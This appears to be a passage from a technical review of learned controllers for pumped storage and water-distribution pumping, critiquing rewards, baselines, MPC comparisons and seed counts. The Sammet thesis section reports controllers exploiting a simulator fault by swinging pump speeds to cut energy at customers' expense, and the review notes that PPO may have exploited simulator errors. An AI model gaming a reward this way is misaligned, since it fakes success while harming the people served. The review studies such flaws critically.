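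Dynamic programming gives the perfect-foresight optimum exactly. The three actions can produce only 17 different water levels, so the calculation for 14 years of hourly prices covers about 6 million combinations of hour, water level and action. Klicks and colleagues express every result as a percentage of this optimum, which makes results from markets with different prices comparable.

The study trained the same DQN-type algorithm on different sets of inputs, using Belgian prices from 2007 to 2009. It chose the best version of each policy on 2010 and 2011, then tested it on 2012 to 2025 and on 39 other European price zones. The baseline rule pumps when the current price is among the lowest 16 percent of prices from the last 34 hours and releases when it is among the highest 32 percent.

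| Percentage of the optimal profit | 2010–2011 | 2012–2025 | Median of 39 other zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rule | 49.7 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| Learned, price and calendar | 78.9 | 28.8 | 5.7 |
| Learned, comparison with recent prices | 26.7 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Learned, 24-hour forecast | 54.9 | 33.4 | 26.8 |
| Learned, all of these inputs | 85.3 | 55.6 | 47.5 |

The policy that received only the price and the calendar did very well in the training years, 2010 and 2011, but worse than the rule in the later period. In the training years, the average price was 51 euros and 5 percent of hours were above 105 euros. In the later period, which includes the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022, 5 percent of hours were above 206 euros and prices fell as low as −500. A policy that has learned to sell at 100 euros may sell in almost every hour of a crisis year and never refill the reservoir.

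Comparing prices only with recent ones solves that problem but obscures how much money is at stake, because a 5-euro difference can look the same as a 200-euro one. The policy with all the inputs avoids both weaknesses. It captured 55.6 percent of the optimum, about 1.5 times as much as the rule, and on average beat the rule in 38 of the 39 other zones.

Klicks and colleagues trained five small models on the training years to predict the next 24 hours of prices from past prices and the calendar, so the forecasts contained no future data. The learned policy had to work with these forecasts, whose average error rose from 5.6 euros per MWh in 2010 and 2011 to 15.2 in the test years. The researchers also set the rule's window and thresholds on the training years alone. This is much fairer than a comparison with a planner that has perfect or useless forecasts.

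Even the best policy lost money in parts of Scandinavia. In northern Norway it scored −19 percent and the rule scored −29 percent, while a plant that never moved any water would have scored zero. Prices there vary little within a day, so the energy lost in pumping and generating costs more than the trade brings in.

The study does not include a planner that uses the same imperfect forecasts, such as MPC with dynamic programming over the next 24 hours. With 17 water levels and three actions, each plan needs only 1,224 evaluations, which takes a computer almost no time. The learned policy may still do better, because it can learn how far to trust a forecast and what stored water is worth beyond the next day. Klicks and colleagues have already built the simulator and forecasts and computed the optimum, so adding this comparison would take little extra work.

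## Can a learned controller run the pumps of a town's water network?

Like the pumped-storage plant, a town's water network stores energy by lifting water. Pumps fill tanks above the town, and gravity carries the water down to the taps, so the operator has some freedom over when to pump. According to *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), water systems use about 4 percent of the world's electricity, and pumping accounts for up to 80 percent of the energy that municipal systems consume. A better schedule could lower the electricity bill, but a bad one can cut off water to homes or leave fire hydrants without pressure.

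### How pumps and tanks share the work

Engineers measure pressure as head, the height in metres to which the water would rise in an open pipe. If the water surface in a tank is 50 m above a kitchen tap, the tap has 50 m of head, or about 5 bar, when no water is flowing. Moving water loses head to friction. Under the formula that US engineers use most, the loss grows with the flow to the power 1.852, so doubling the flow multiplies the loss by 3.6. Homes far from a tank therefore have their lowest pressure when the whole town is using water.

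Tank levels also affect the pumps. A pump delivers less water the higher it has to push it, so a tank fills more slowly as its level rises. EPANET's *The Network Model*, a chapter of the simulator's manual, gives a standard curve for this relationship. On that curve, a pump designed for 100 litres per second at 50 m of head delivers 114 litres per second against 45 m and 84 against 55 m.

*The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) describes how people operate a real system of this kind. Four pumps of different sizes, each either on or off, supply two tanks that together hold 16,000 cubic metres. The tanks stand 47 m above the pumps and are 10 m deep. The operators fill them before the daily peak in demand and then let the level fall, which replaces old water with fresh. They keep at least 3 m of water in the tanks for emergencies. Frequent switching wears out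 equipment, so they generally use each pump no more than once a day.

These aims conflict. Electricity costs the same all day in that system, but suppose that night power were 10 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper. One metre of water in the tanks is 1,600 cubic metres, and lifting it takes about 320 kWh at 70 percent efficiency. Pumping that metre at night instead of by day would save about 32 euros. The operator gives up that saving every day for each metre held back for emergencies, so a controller scored only on its electricity bill will use the reserve.

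### How EPANET computes an hour

EPANET, the simulator used in most of these studies, models a network as junctions, tanks and reservoirs connected by pipes, pumps and valves. At the start of each hour, it takes the tank levels, the demand at every junction and which pumps are running. It then solves for flows and pressures at which the water entering each junction equals the water leaving it, and the head lost along each pipe matches the friction that its flow causes. EPANET adjusts its estimate until the flows change by less than about a thousandth from one trial to the next.

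EPANET then updates the tank levels. If a tank 10 m across gains 20 litres per second, it takes in 72 cubic metres in the hour and its water level rises by 0.92 m. The new level is the starting point for the next hour. When a tank reaches its maximum level, EPANET stops the inflow, so the simulated tank doesn't spill.

The user also has to choose what happens when pressure is too low, and US EPA's *Analyzing a Network* describes the two options. In a demand-driven analysis, every junction receives its full demand even if the calculated pressure is negative, which is physically impossible. In a pressure-driven analysis, the supply falls with the pressure P:

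supply = full demand × [(P − P_min) / (P_req − P_min)]^0.5

A junction receives no water below P_min and its full demand above P_req. With P_min at 0 and P_req at 20 m, a junction with 5 m of head gets half its demand. But P_req defaults to 0.1, so a user who switches to pressure-driven analysis without raising it will see almost no shortages until the pressure is nearly zero.

Demand-driven analysis is the default in EPANET and was the only option before version 2.2, according to that version's release notes. In this mode, a controller cannot fail to supply the town, because the simulator delivers the water demanded whatever the pressure. A benchmark that scores controllers on unmet demand therefore needs the pressure-driven option.

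WDSEnv, the water task in Gym4ReaL, scores controllers on the share of demand they meet, but neither Salaorni and colleagues nor the task's documentation page, *WDSEnv*, states whether the analysis is demand-driven or pressure-driven. It may be demand-driven, since that is the default and the task runs on Epynet, a Python interface to EPANET that the paper dates to 2016, before EPANET 2.2 existed. But Salaorni and colleagues write that their learned policy kept the share of demand met "high", which suggests that the share can vary.

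A user can find out by checking the demand model in the network's input file, or by leaving both pumps off and seeing whether the share of demand met ever falls below 1. If it doesn't, the reward depends only on how full the tanks are, and a policy that never pumped would get a perfect score until the tanks ran dry.

### What WDSEnv rewards

WDSEnv simulates Anytown, a small test network with two pumps and one reservoir. Every hour for a week, the policy receives 27 numbers: the two tank levels, the 22 junction pressures, the average demand over the last six hours, and the sine and cosine of the time of day. It then chooses whether to run both pumps, either one alone, or neither.

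Salaorni and colleagues sorted the synthetic demand into 21 normal files, five stressful and five extreme, each covering 53 weeks. The extreme files are meant to resemble events such as heatwaves. They make up 16 percent of the data but, by default, only 5 percent of the training weeks.

The reward for each hour has two parts. The first is the share of the town's demand that the network met, from 0 to 1. The second is a penalty for each tank above 90 percent of its maximum level. It is zero at 90 percent and grows in a straight line to 1 when the tank is full. The paper prints this term with a plus sign, which would reward full tanks, but the text calls it a penalty, and the results fit that reading. With the penalty subtracted, the scores for a single hour come out like this:

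| Demand met | Both tanks at | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 85% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.0 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.5 |

An hour with half the town's water missing therefore scores better than an hour of full supply with nearly full tanks. In the main text the penalty ranges from 0 to 1, but the sum over two tanks can reach 2, so the code may divide by the number of tanks. If it does, the third row would score 0.5, the same as the fourth.

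A tank that is 10 percent full also scores as well as one that is 85 percent full, as long as demand is met. Salaorni and colleagues call the goal resilience, but the reward does not count the stored water that would supply the town during a power cut or a fire. An extreme week can penalise low tanks indirectly by causing shortages, but only if the simulator can represent shortages.

The reward also leaves out electricity, pump starts and water age. A policy can switch both pumps every hour without penalty, and it earns no extra reward for pumping at night. EPANET could supply most of the missing terms, since it computes each pump's energy use and cost from an efficiency curve and a price schedule, and it can track water age.

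### Why DQN beat the default rule

Salaorni and colleagues trained DQN on this task and compared it with four policies over 20 test weeks. One acted at random, one always ran only the first pump, and one always ran only the second. The fourth was the default rule in Anytown's input file, which starts a pump when its tank falls below 5 m and stops it above 8 m. DQN had the highest average score and varied little from week to week. Salaorni and colleagues say it learned to pump more cautiously, which lowered the risk of overflow while still meeting most of the demand.

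The two one-pump policies are weak baselines because they ignore the tank levels. The default rule is a stronger baseline, but its thresholds weren't chosen for this reward. The penalty starts at 90 percent of the maximum level, so stopping a pump at 8 m avoids it only if the tank is at least 8.9 m deep, and the paper does not give the depth. The rule also switches each pump according to the level of one tank, although the pipes connect both tanks, so a pump that is refilling the first can overfill the second. If the rule acts only once an hour, as DQN does, a tank can rise well past 8 m before its pump stops.

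Lowering the thresholds would probably remove much of the penalty. The rule has four numbers to adjust, and a simulated week takes 73 seconds, so trying 20 settings on ten weeks each would take about four hours. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of DQN's lead comes from better decisions and how much from comparing it with a rule written for a different purpose. The rule needs one working level sensor per pump, while DQN depends on 24 level and pressure readings, any of which could fail or be falsified.

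The test weeks may also contain few emergencies. If they follow the training probabilities, 20 weeks include one extreme week on average and have a 36 percent chance of including none. This partly explains the low variance, which Salaorni and colleagues consider crucial for safety. The environment comes with 1,000 test profiles, so each demand class could be scored separately.

### Pumps that can change speed

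Salaorni and colleagues say WDSEnv is limited to on/off control because neither Epynet nor EPANET supports variable speed. This is wrong for EPANET. According to its manual, every pump has a relative speed, which is 1 at the nominal speed and 0.5 at half speed, and a user can change it by the clock or when a tank reaches a certain level. Flow changes in proportion to speed, and head in proportion to the square of speed. A pump at 80 percent speed produces 80 percent of the flow at 64 percent of the head, for about half the power.

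The savings depend on the height of the tanks. At 84 percent speed, the pump from the earlier example produces just enough head to reach a tank 47 m above it, so no water flows. Variable speed helps most where pumps work mainly against friction and push water directly to customers.

Researchers have used this feature for learned control since at least 2020, when Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth trained a variant of DQN to set pump speeds in two simulated networks (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*). The policy receives the junction pressures and current pump speeds. At each step it slightly raises or lowers one pump's speed or changes nothing, and it stops after several steps without a change.

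Half of the score is the share of junctions with acceptable pressure, five sixteenths is pump efficiency, and three sixteenths is the share of water that comes from the pumps rather than the tanks. Hajgató and colleagues say they chose these weights arbitrarily. In a network the size of Anytown, bringing one more junction to acceptable pressure would count as much as a 7-point gain in relative efficiency.

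One study compared a learned policy with conventional optimisers, including Nelder-Mead and differential evolution, which try many pump speed settings in a simulator and keep the best. The policy scored more than 98 percent as well as the best optimiser and was about twice as fast. On a real network, it would work from pressure sensors and need no simulator in operation, whereas the optimisers would still need one to test each setting.

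Each test in the experiment presents one random pattern of demand, and the policy chooses the best pump speeds for that moment alone. The score also discourages any flow into or out of the tanks, whereas a good daily schedule depends on filling them at night and emptying them by day. Hajgató and colleagues suggest using the policy as a fast component within a scheduler that sets the tank flows.

Later software, such as EPyT-Control, a toolkit for training controllers on EPANET networks, also includes pump-speed actions. *WaterAdmin* (2026), which uses AI agents to run a network, lets them set speeds between 0.3 and 3 times nominal on NET3, one of EPANET's example networks. It uses the pressure-driven analysis, so shortages can occur in the simulation. But a pump at triple speed would have to produce nine times its normal head, which few real pumps could withstand. EPANET's own rules control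 the pumps at the tanks, so the agents do not schedule the storage.

### Learning from a utility's own records

Donâncio and colleagues published three years of minute-by-minute sensor data from their water system, along with a simulator that hydraulic specialists checked. An episode is one day, or 1,440 decisions, and each minute the policy picks one of the four pumps or none.

Their reward includes much of what WDSEnv omits, with terms for efficient pumping, for tank levels below the 3 m reserve and for water quality, which requires the level to fall below 6 m at some point each day. Each switch is penalised like 30 extra minutes of pumping, but the first start of each pump in a day carries no penalty, which matches the operators' habit. Each episode starts where the last one ended, so a policy that empties the tanks by midnight begins the next day with empty tanks. When tank levels are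 reset for each test day, a policy can appear to save money by using up water that must be replaced the next morning.

Limits on switching make ordinary trial and error awkward. If a policy picks a random action in 5 percent of minutes, a common setting, it will choose a different pump, or none, about 58 times a day and then switch back, making roughly 115 changes. The operators use each pump about once a day. Policies that explore this way hardly ever produce the long steady runs that make up a good schedule.

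Donâncio and colleagues therefore also propose learning from the records alone. The records cover about 1.6 million minutes, but the operators rarely switched pumps, so a pump starts in at most a few thousand of them. They report that in their earlier work, policies learned from a large dataset of this kind outperformed the human operators. The testbed paper describes the problem and a starting method but does not include a new comparison with the operators.

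Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks*, worked with a larger utility that has six pump and valve stations, six reservoirs and 18 demand zones. They used machine learning to build a simulator from records covering 2019 to 2023, then trained PPO to set all six stations every 15 minutes. One version received only the reservoir levels and learned to keep them within limits. The other also received the time and the day's 96 electricity prices, and its reward gave 70 percent of the weight to keeping the levels within limits and 30 percent to energy. They tested both on 330 days from the records.

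| Controller | Total distance outside the limits | Number of violations | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's own operation | 51,475 | 9,493 | Reference |
| PPO, limits only | 5,314 | 661 | 1.1% higher |
| PPO, limits and cost | 5,974 | 1,192 | 0.2% lower |

The learned policies violated the reservoir limits 87 to 93 percent less often than the utility had, but they barely changed the bill. If each violation is one reservoir reading outside its range, the utility was outside the limits in about 5 percent of readings. Its operators may have treated the limits as less strict than the reward made them, or accepted violations for reasons the data don't show.

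The version that received only the reservoir levels also had the fewest violations. A controller can evidently keep levels within a range without knowing the time, the demand or the price, so simple rules based on the levels might do nearly as well, but Patel and colleagues did not test any.

The comparison is also weak because it sets the utility's measured reservoir levels against simulated levels for PPO. PPO trained on that simulator and could have learned to exploit its errors. Patel and colleagues report that even when they replayed control settings from similar past days, the simulator's errors could accumulate over 24 hours until the simulated levels broke the limits. They also don't say whether they kept the 330 test days out of the training data.

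Changing the settings every 15 minutes would wear out pumps, so the researchers trained a third policy that could act only every two hours, or at most 12 times a day. On 40 further test days, it had 60 percent fewer violations than the utility and cut costs by 0.25 percent, compared with 80 percent and 0.56 percent for the unrestricted policy. The operators in Donâncio and colleagues' system make fewer than 12 changes a day.

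Patel and colleagues do not recommend giving PPO control of the whole day at first. Their hybrid method proposes the settings from the past day most like the current one, and PPO takes over only around the hours in which the simulator predicts a violation. When PPO acted only during those hours, the total distance outside the limits fell by 22 percent in that period and 13 percent afterwards. When it started earlier, the reductions were 29 percent in that period and 10 percent afterwards. These reductions are much smaller than those from full control, although the test cases differed.

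### Pumps that see only part of the network

Anytown's policy receives every pressure in the network, which requires sensors and communication links throughout the town. In *Decentralized Operation of Urban Water Distribution Networks Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Sammet (2025) studied giving each pump its own controller and less information. The first test network has two pumps and four groups of customers on a ring of pipes. Sammet rewarded the controllers for meeting demand with as little power as possible.

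Early training exposed a fault in the simulator. After a rapid change from high speed to low and back, a simulated pump stopped working for a while and used no power. The controllers learned to swing between full and minimum speed to trigger the fault, which saved energy but made the service to customers worse. Sammet stopped this by giving the controllers only the demands as input. Demand was constant within an episode, so each controller had to hold one speed throughout. The model also lacked the one-way valves that real pumps have, so Sammet added a penalty for water flowing backwards.

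The thesis then compared controllers that knew all four demands with controllers that knew only the two nearest. Sammet trained each type with seven seeds and tested it on 19 demand patterns. When the network was more than half loaded, both types used about the same power. At low loads, the controllers that knew all four demands saved up to about 35 watts. The pumps together use roughly 250 watts at full speed.

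The controllers with partial information failed to meet demand in six of the 19 hand-picked patterns, typically when customers near one pump needed little water and those near the other needed a lot. These patterns were rare in training, and a standard evaluation on 1,000 patterns drawn the same way as the training data showed no failures. Controllers that trained for a fifth as long did not fail, but they used more power.

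All the learned controllers used much less power than the baseline at low loads, but the baseline always ran both pumps at full speed. Sammet writes that utilities typically run their pumps to hold a set pressure, which would have been a fairer comparison. One of the rewards in the thesis is based on the observation that if every customer's valve is partly closed, the pressure is higher than anyone needs. If the valves can report their positions, an engineer could turn this into a good rule, without any training, by programming the pumps to slow down until the most open valve is 95 percent open.

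In a second network with one pump, one tank and one group of customers, demand exceeded the pump's capacity in the morning and again in the evening. The pump and the tank valve had separate controllers, which had to store water in quiet hours and save some of it for the second peak. Controllers that learned independently never managed this. A method called FACMAC, which scores the controllers' joint result during training but lets each act alone afterwards, succeeded after careful tuning. The reward counted only demand, not the cost of electricity.

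### Comparison with model predictive control

MPC suits this problem because a tank's level depends simply on the water flowing in and out. If the planner chooses the pump flows directly, the tank equations are linear and an optimiser can solve them quickly. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses such a model for the Richmond network in Yorkshire, with six tanks, six pump flows and ten demands that repeat every 24 hours. The controller minimises the cost of pumping energy plus a penalty for sudden changes, while hard limits keep the tanks and pumps within range. If the lower limit on the tanks is high enough, it also maintains an emergency reserve.

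The simple model omits the friction and pressures that EPANET calculates, and demand forecasts are never exact. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) deals with both errors together. The method uses simulations and demand data to estimate how wrong the tank model can be, then plans pumping that keeps the tanks within limits for any error up to that size. The plan also specifies how the pumps will respond to errors as they appear, so it can be less cautious than a fixed schedule. On a model of Randers, a medium-sized Danish town, this controller kept the tanks within limits better than ordinary MPC and better than a version that simply tightened the limits, with comparable economic performance.

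None of the learned schedules from Salaorni, Donâncio, Patel or Sammet was tested against a controller of this kind. Patel and colleagues argue for learned control because genetic algorithms, a popular way to optimise pump schedules, can take hours. That argument does not apply to MPC. Hajgató and colleagues, who also argue for learned control, note that a two-layer form of MPC can run large networks in real time, citing the Barcelona network.

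For Anytown, researchers could calculate a close approximation of the perfect-foresight optimum. With 50 levels for each of the two tanks, 24 hours and four actions, dynamic programming needs 240,000 one-hour simulations for a day of known demand. At WDSEnv's speed, that takes about 29 hours on one processor, or less than four on eight. Readers would learn much more from DQN's score as a percentage of this optimum than from its lead over the default rule. The reward would first have to include electricity and a reserve, because otherwise the optimum would be a schedule that no utility wants.

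Yang and colleagues combine learned control with a controller that the operator already trusts, such as one that simply keeps the tanks near a normal level. They measure risk by how far the water is from that level and how hard the pumps are working, and add it up over time. In every hour h the learned controller must satisfy

total risk up to h, learned ≤ (1 + λ) × total risk up to h, trusted

With λ = 0.2, the learned controller may accumulate at most 20 percent more risk than the trusted one would have under the same demand. Yang and colleagues prove that their method keeps to this limit however bad the learned advice is, and show that averaging the two controllers' actions cannot guarantee it. A larger λ leaves more room to cut costs and carbon emissions. In tests on a building's water supply, their method reduced both compared with traditional controllers that only maintain the water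 level.

The guarantee applies to the running total of risk, not to each hour. If the trusted controller would have accumulated 100 units of risk by the evening and the learned one has accumulated 40, the learned one may add up to 80 more almost at once, which could mean a nearly empty tank. A utility that needs 3 m of water in the tank for fires at all times would have to add that as a separate limit.

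## How much of a reported win comes from the opponent and the way of counting?

Every result in the last four sections compares a learned controller with another controller, so its size depends on both. It also depends on how many times the researchers trained the learned controller and on what they counted.

### Six kinds of opponent

The opponents in these studies fall roughly into this order, from easiest to hardest to beat:

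1. Random or constant actions, such as always releasing as much water as possible.
2. An untuned rule, which reacts to conditions but has thresholds that nobody adjusted for the task.
3. A tuned rule, whose thresholds somebody chose by trying many values in the same simulator.
4. The human operator's record, meaning what people did on the same days.
5. An optimiser with realistic forecasts, such as MPC.
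6. The perfect-foresight optimum.

The order is only approximate. At Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, a fixed-zone rule did worse than choosing a lift at random. The operator's record is the hardest to rank, because operators meet obligations that the reward leaves out and may score poorly on a measure they never tried to maximise.

The table places the four Gym4ReaL results on this scale.

| Task | Opponents the learned controller beat | Hardest kind among them | Harder opponents within reach |
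|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | Random, middle and maximum releases; average of past demand | Untuned rule | Operator's releases, dynamic programming |
| Lift | Random; longest queue first; shortest queue first | Untuned rule | Collective control, dynamic programming |
| Microgrid | Random; battery share fixed at 0, 0.5 or 1 | Constant action | Tuned rule, MPC |
| Water network | Random; one pump always on; default tank-level rule | Untuned rule | Tuned thresholds, MPC |

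Each microgrid opponent submits the same number every hour, despite names such as "battery first" that suggest a strategy. Constant actions do better here than on the dam because the number is a share of the surplus or shortfall, and the simulator calculates the amount each hour.

Simple opponents are worth including. If PPO could not beat random releases, that would point to a fault in the reward or the code. Many sites also run on rules. *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization*, an article on learned control in buildings, describes manually tuned rules as the traditional controllers there, cheap and simple but sometimes far from optimal. That supports a comparison with a tuned rule, which none of the four tasks includes.

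Salaorni and colleagues also built the suite mainly for researchers who compare learning algorithms, and ranking PPO against DQN doesn't require MPC. But they published results for only one learning algorithm on each of the dam, microgrid and water tasks, and for two closely related ones on the lift, so the infrastructure results rank hardly any algorithms.

### The share of the possible gain

A percentage improvement over a rule does not show how much room for improvement there was. A more useful figure is the share of the possible gain:

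share = (learned − rule) / (optimum − rule)

A share of 0 means the learned controller matched the rule, and a share of 1 means it matched the perfect-foresight optimum. A negative share means it did worse than the rule. The formula works for costs as well as profits.

Suppose a battery earns 100,000 euros a year under a simple rule and 130,000 under a learned controller, a 30 percent win. If perfect foresight would have earned 400,000, the learned controller captured 30,000 of a possible 300,000 euros in gains, or 10 percent. In the pumped-storage study by Klicks and colleagues, the best policy earned 55.6 percent of the optimal profit and the rule earned 37.4 percent. The policy therefore made about 49 percent more money than the rule and captured 29 percent of the possible gain (18.2 / 62.6).

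Percentages have another weakness when the score has no natural zero. Suppose a dam rule scores −200 for the year and a learned policy scores −150, an improvement of 25 percent. If the designer adds a bonus of one point per day, the scores become 165 and 215 and the improvement becomes 30 percent, although both policies release the same water as before. The share of the possible gain stays the same, because the bonus cancels out of both the achieved gain and the possible gain.

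The share still depends on the opponent, so it is informative only if the opponent is a good rule. If the battery's opponent had traded at random and lost a million euros a year, the learned controller would have captured 1.13 million of a possible 1.4 million euros, or 81 percent.

A learner's share can also be low because some of the future is unpredictable. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) used five small control problems to compare ordinary MPC, which assumed no disturbances, with an MPC that knew all the disturbances in advance. They tuned ordinary MPC, PPO and SAC with the same search software, then trained PPO and SAC with five seeds each.

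In one problem, the controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart despite random noise. Knowing the noise in advance cut the penalty by 88 percent on average, but the better of the two learners lost to ordinary MPC in all five runs, because random noise has no pattern to learn. In another version, the cart ran on an uneven track with friction that the MPC's model left out. That force followed a pattern, and SAC beat MPC in all five runs, by about 8 percent on average. In the other three problems, advance knowledge cut the penalty by at most 11 percent, and MPC won every time. Reinforcement learning won one of the five problems against a tuned planner. These are textbook problems, far smaller than a river or a town, so this tally may not carry over to systems of that size.

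River inflow is only partly predictable. Spring snowmelt follows a pattern, but nobody can predict the exact day of a thunderstorm next month. A learned dam controller with a share of 30 percent might therefore be close to the best anyone could do or far from it. Scoring an optimiser with realistic forecasts on the same years would help to tell which.

Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the difficulty by constructing artificial tasks with known best policies, so they can compute exactly how far a learner falls short at every step. Such tasks can show why PPO or SAC fails, but not how either would compare with the controller at a particular dam.

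### The drainage station at IJmuiden

*Reinforcement learning for water system control* (Lambregts, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares a learned controller with both MPC and the operators' record. It simulates the station that drains the canals around Amsterdam and Utrecht into the North Sea. The water must stay between 0.55 and 0.30 m below the Dutch reference level. At low tide the operator can open a gate and drain almost for free. At other times the station must pump, and the cost depends on the electricity price and the sea level.

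Every hour, a DQN controller chose among doing nothing, ten pumping rates and several gate settings. It received the recorded prices, tides and inflows for the next 48 hours, so there were no forecast errors. Lambregts set the penalty for leaving the range to at least ten times the cost of an hour's pumping at full power and the highest forecast price. The test covered 2019 and 2020, which were not in the training data.

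| | Pumping cost over two years | Time outside the range | Highest level (limit −0.30 m) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | €116,000 | 0.3% | −0.265 m | 37 seconds |
| MPC | €74,000 | 5.5% | −0.278 m | 3.6 hours |
| Operators | about €795,000 (estimate) | 0.09% | −0.28 m | – |

The learned controller's pumping cost 57 percent more than MPC's, a gap Lambregts rounds to about 50 percent. It used the gate about as well as MPC but chose when to pump mainly by the water level, with no clear link to the price. In a test week with extremely negative prices, MPC earned 840 euros by pumping, while the learned controller paid 400 euros.

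The same controller is 85 percent cheaper than the operators and achieves 94 percent of the saving that MPC does (679,000 / 721,000). Replacing it with MPC would still cut the remaining bill by more than a third, though a reader who saw only those two percentages would think it nearly as good as MPC. The operators' cost is so high that almost any sensible controller would have achieved most of the saving.

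That cost is also only a rough estimate. Lambregts inferred the pumping from recorded water levels, using a model that treats the whole canal system as one basin. He then priced it on the day-ahead market, although the station buys its electricity in advance on the futures market. The operators spread the gate's discharge over as long a period as possible, which reduces how much it can drain, and kept the water near the middle of the range. Part of the 795,000 euros was probably spent because they operated more cautiously than the simulation requires.

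The learned controller's better safety record also needs correcting, because it had a hand-written override during testing and MPC did not. The override stopped all drainage when the water fell to −0.53 m and forced the maximum discharge when it rose to −0.32 m. MPC twice let the water fall far below the range, to about −0.74 m, which Lambregts says the same override would easily have prevented. If only the upper limit counts, MPC was outside the range 2.1 percent of the time.

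Some of MPC's savings came from running close to that limit. A safety margin would have raised its costs, so the cost gap at equal safety is probably smaller than 57 percent, though nobody has measured it.

Lambregts considers speed the learned controller's main advantage, since it produced its plans about 300 times faster. But the slower method needed only 3.6 hours of computing for two years of operation, or about 0.7 seconds per simulated hour, which is fast enough for a pumping station. The extra speed would matter with a much more detailed model of the canals, which Lambregts proposes as the next step.

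### One training run or many

A training seed fixes the random choices in one training run, such as the network's starting weights and its exploratory actions. Salaorni and colleagues list one seed for each infrastructure task, 123 for the dam and 42 for the other three. For the currency-trading task they used six, and the PPO policies they plotted from three of those seeds trade in visibly different ways. All the runs used the same historical prices, so the differences come from chance in the training, although Salaorni and colleagues see them as a sign of how random the environment is.

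Test results vary for two separate reasons. One policy scores differently in a wet year and a dry year, and two training runs produce different policies. If researchers train m policies and test each on the same n episodes, the uncertainty of the average score is approximately

uncertainty² = (spread between runs)² / m + (spread between episodes)² / n

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between training runs and 10 points between test episodes, and researchers test one policy on 25 episodes. A 95% confidence interval computed from the episodes alone is about ±4 points. Including the variation between runs, the standard error for the method's average score is √(100 + 4), or about 10 points, which gives an interval of about ±20. Testing the same policy on 2,500 episodes would shrink the published interval to ±0.4 but leave the true one at about ±20. Researchers cannot estimate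 the spread between runs from a single run.

The published intervals for the four tasks cover 13 years, 30 hours of lift traffic, 28 households and 20 weeks of water demand, with one trained policy per algorithm. They measure how each policy's performance varies with conditions. The water controller's scores varied little from week to week, but a utility that repeated the training might get a less steady controller.

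A single run is enough when, for example, a utility has already trained the policy it will install and only needs to know how that policy performs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, makes a similar distinction. It accepts a single seed when the measured quantity varies little and the trial itself shows how little, but not for claims that a training method improves results or is stable across runs.

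The word "seed" can also mislead. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends freezing the policy, switching off exploration, testing several episodes per scenario and seed, and computing confidence intervals. Its example program passes the seeds to the simulator and tests only one trained policy, so even a hundred seeds would not show how much results vary between training runs.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (*CRAX*, 2026) measured how many training runs are enough to estimate a score. They trained eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds each. With two seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval was about ±90 percent of the average score. It narrowed to ±40 percent with three seeds and ±22 percent with five, and further seeds helped only a little. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs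 happened to have similar scores. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about ±30 percent at 20 seeds, because in some runs the algorithm never learned anything useful.

Picking the best algorithm can take far more runs. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, puts the number at hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm and task. A standard rule of thumb in statistics explains why. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two methods, each needs about

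16 × (spread between runs / difference)²

training runs. If the difference is as large as the spread, 16 runs are enough. If it is a tenth of the spread, each method needs 1,600.

The dam simulation is fast enough for 20 training runs. Even on the slow water network, 20 runs of 100 simulated weeks would take about 40 hours on one processor, which a university group could manage.

Researchers can also choose which run to report. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping the best run is sensible in practice, but they should choose it on one set of data and test it on another. For the trading task, Salaorni and colleagues trained on data from 2019 and 2020, chose the best model on 2021 and tested it on 2022.

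### What the score counts

A controller can have the higher average score despite one terrible week. In the water task, a perfect week scores 168 points, one per hour. Suppose controller A scores 160 in each of 20 test weeks, while controller B scores 165 in 19 weeks and 80 in the other, perhaps because the town got only half its water for most of that week. B has the higher average, 160.75, but a utility would choose A to avoid a week like that.

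Which controller a water authority would prefer at IJmuiden also depends on whether it cares more about how long the water stays above the upper limit or how high it rises. The learned controller spent less time above the limit than MPC, but its highest level was 1.3 cm higher. Most of MPC's violations were less than a centimetre. Neither controller let the water rise above −0.20 m, the level at which the authorities begin closing off part of the system to protect Amsterdam.

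Tomilin and colleagues report reward and safety separately, and the best algorithm depends on which measure is used. Across 24 combinations of task and difficulty, the algorithm P3O most often had the highest reward among those that stayed within the safety limit, in eight cases, but it stayed within the limit in only 71 percent of the combinations. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty for unsafe behaviour during training, stayed within the limit in 96 percent and had the highest reward in two. The limit applies to the average over many episodes, so even a "safe" policy can have individual episodes well above it.

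Operators can't work out the separate outcomes they care about from a single combined reward. A dam operator would want the number of flood days, the highest lake level and the volume of unmet demand, while a building manager would want the number of passengers delivered and the longest wait. The simulators already compute most of these quantities at every step, so reporting them would take little extra work.

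### Who got the tuning

Learning algorithms have many settings that the designer must choose, such as the learning rate and network size. Lambregts trained about 300 models from scratch on the Dutch national supercomputer to find good settings for DQN, then tried five other algorithms with the same settings. Those algorithms needed much more computation to run.

| Algorithm | Pumping cost over two years | Time outside the range |
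|---|---|---|
| DQN | €116,000 | 0.3% |
| PPO | €242,000 | 0.8% |
| Dueling DQN (a variant of DQN) | €275,000 | 0.04% |
| TRPO (a predecessor of PPO) | €300,000 | 0.8% |
| Actor-critic | €378,000 | 0.4% |
| A2C (advantage actor-critic) | €553,000 | 0.1% |

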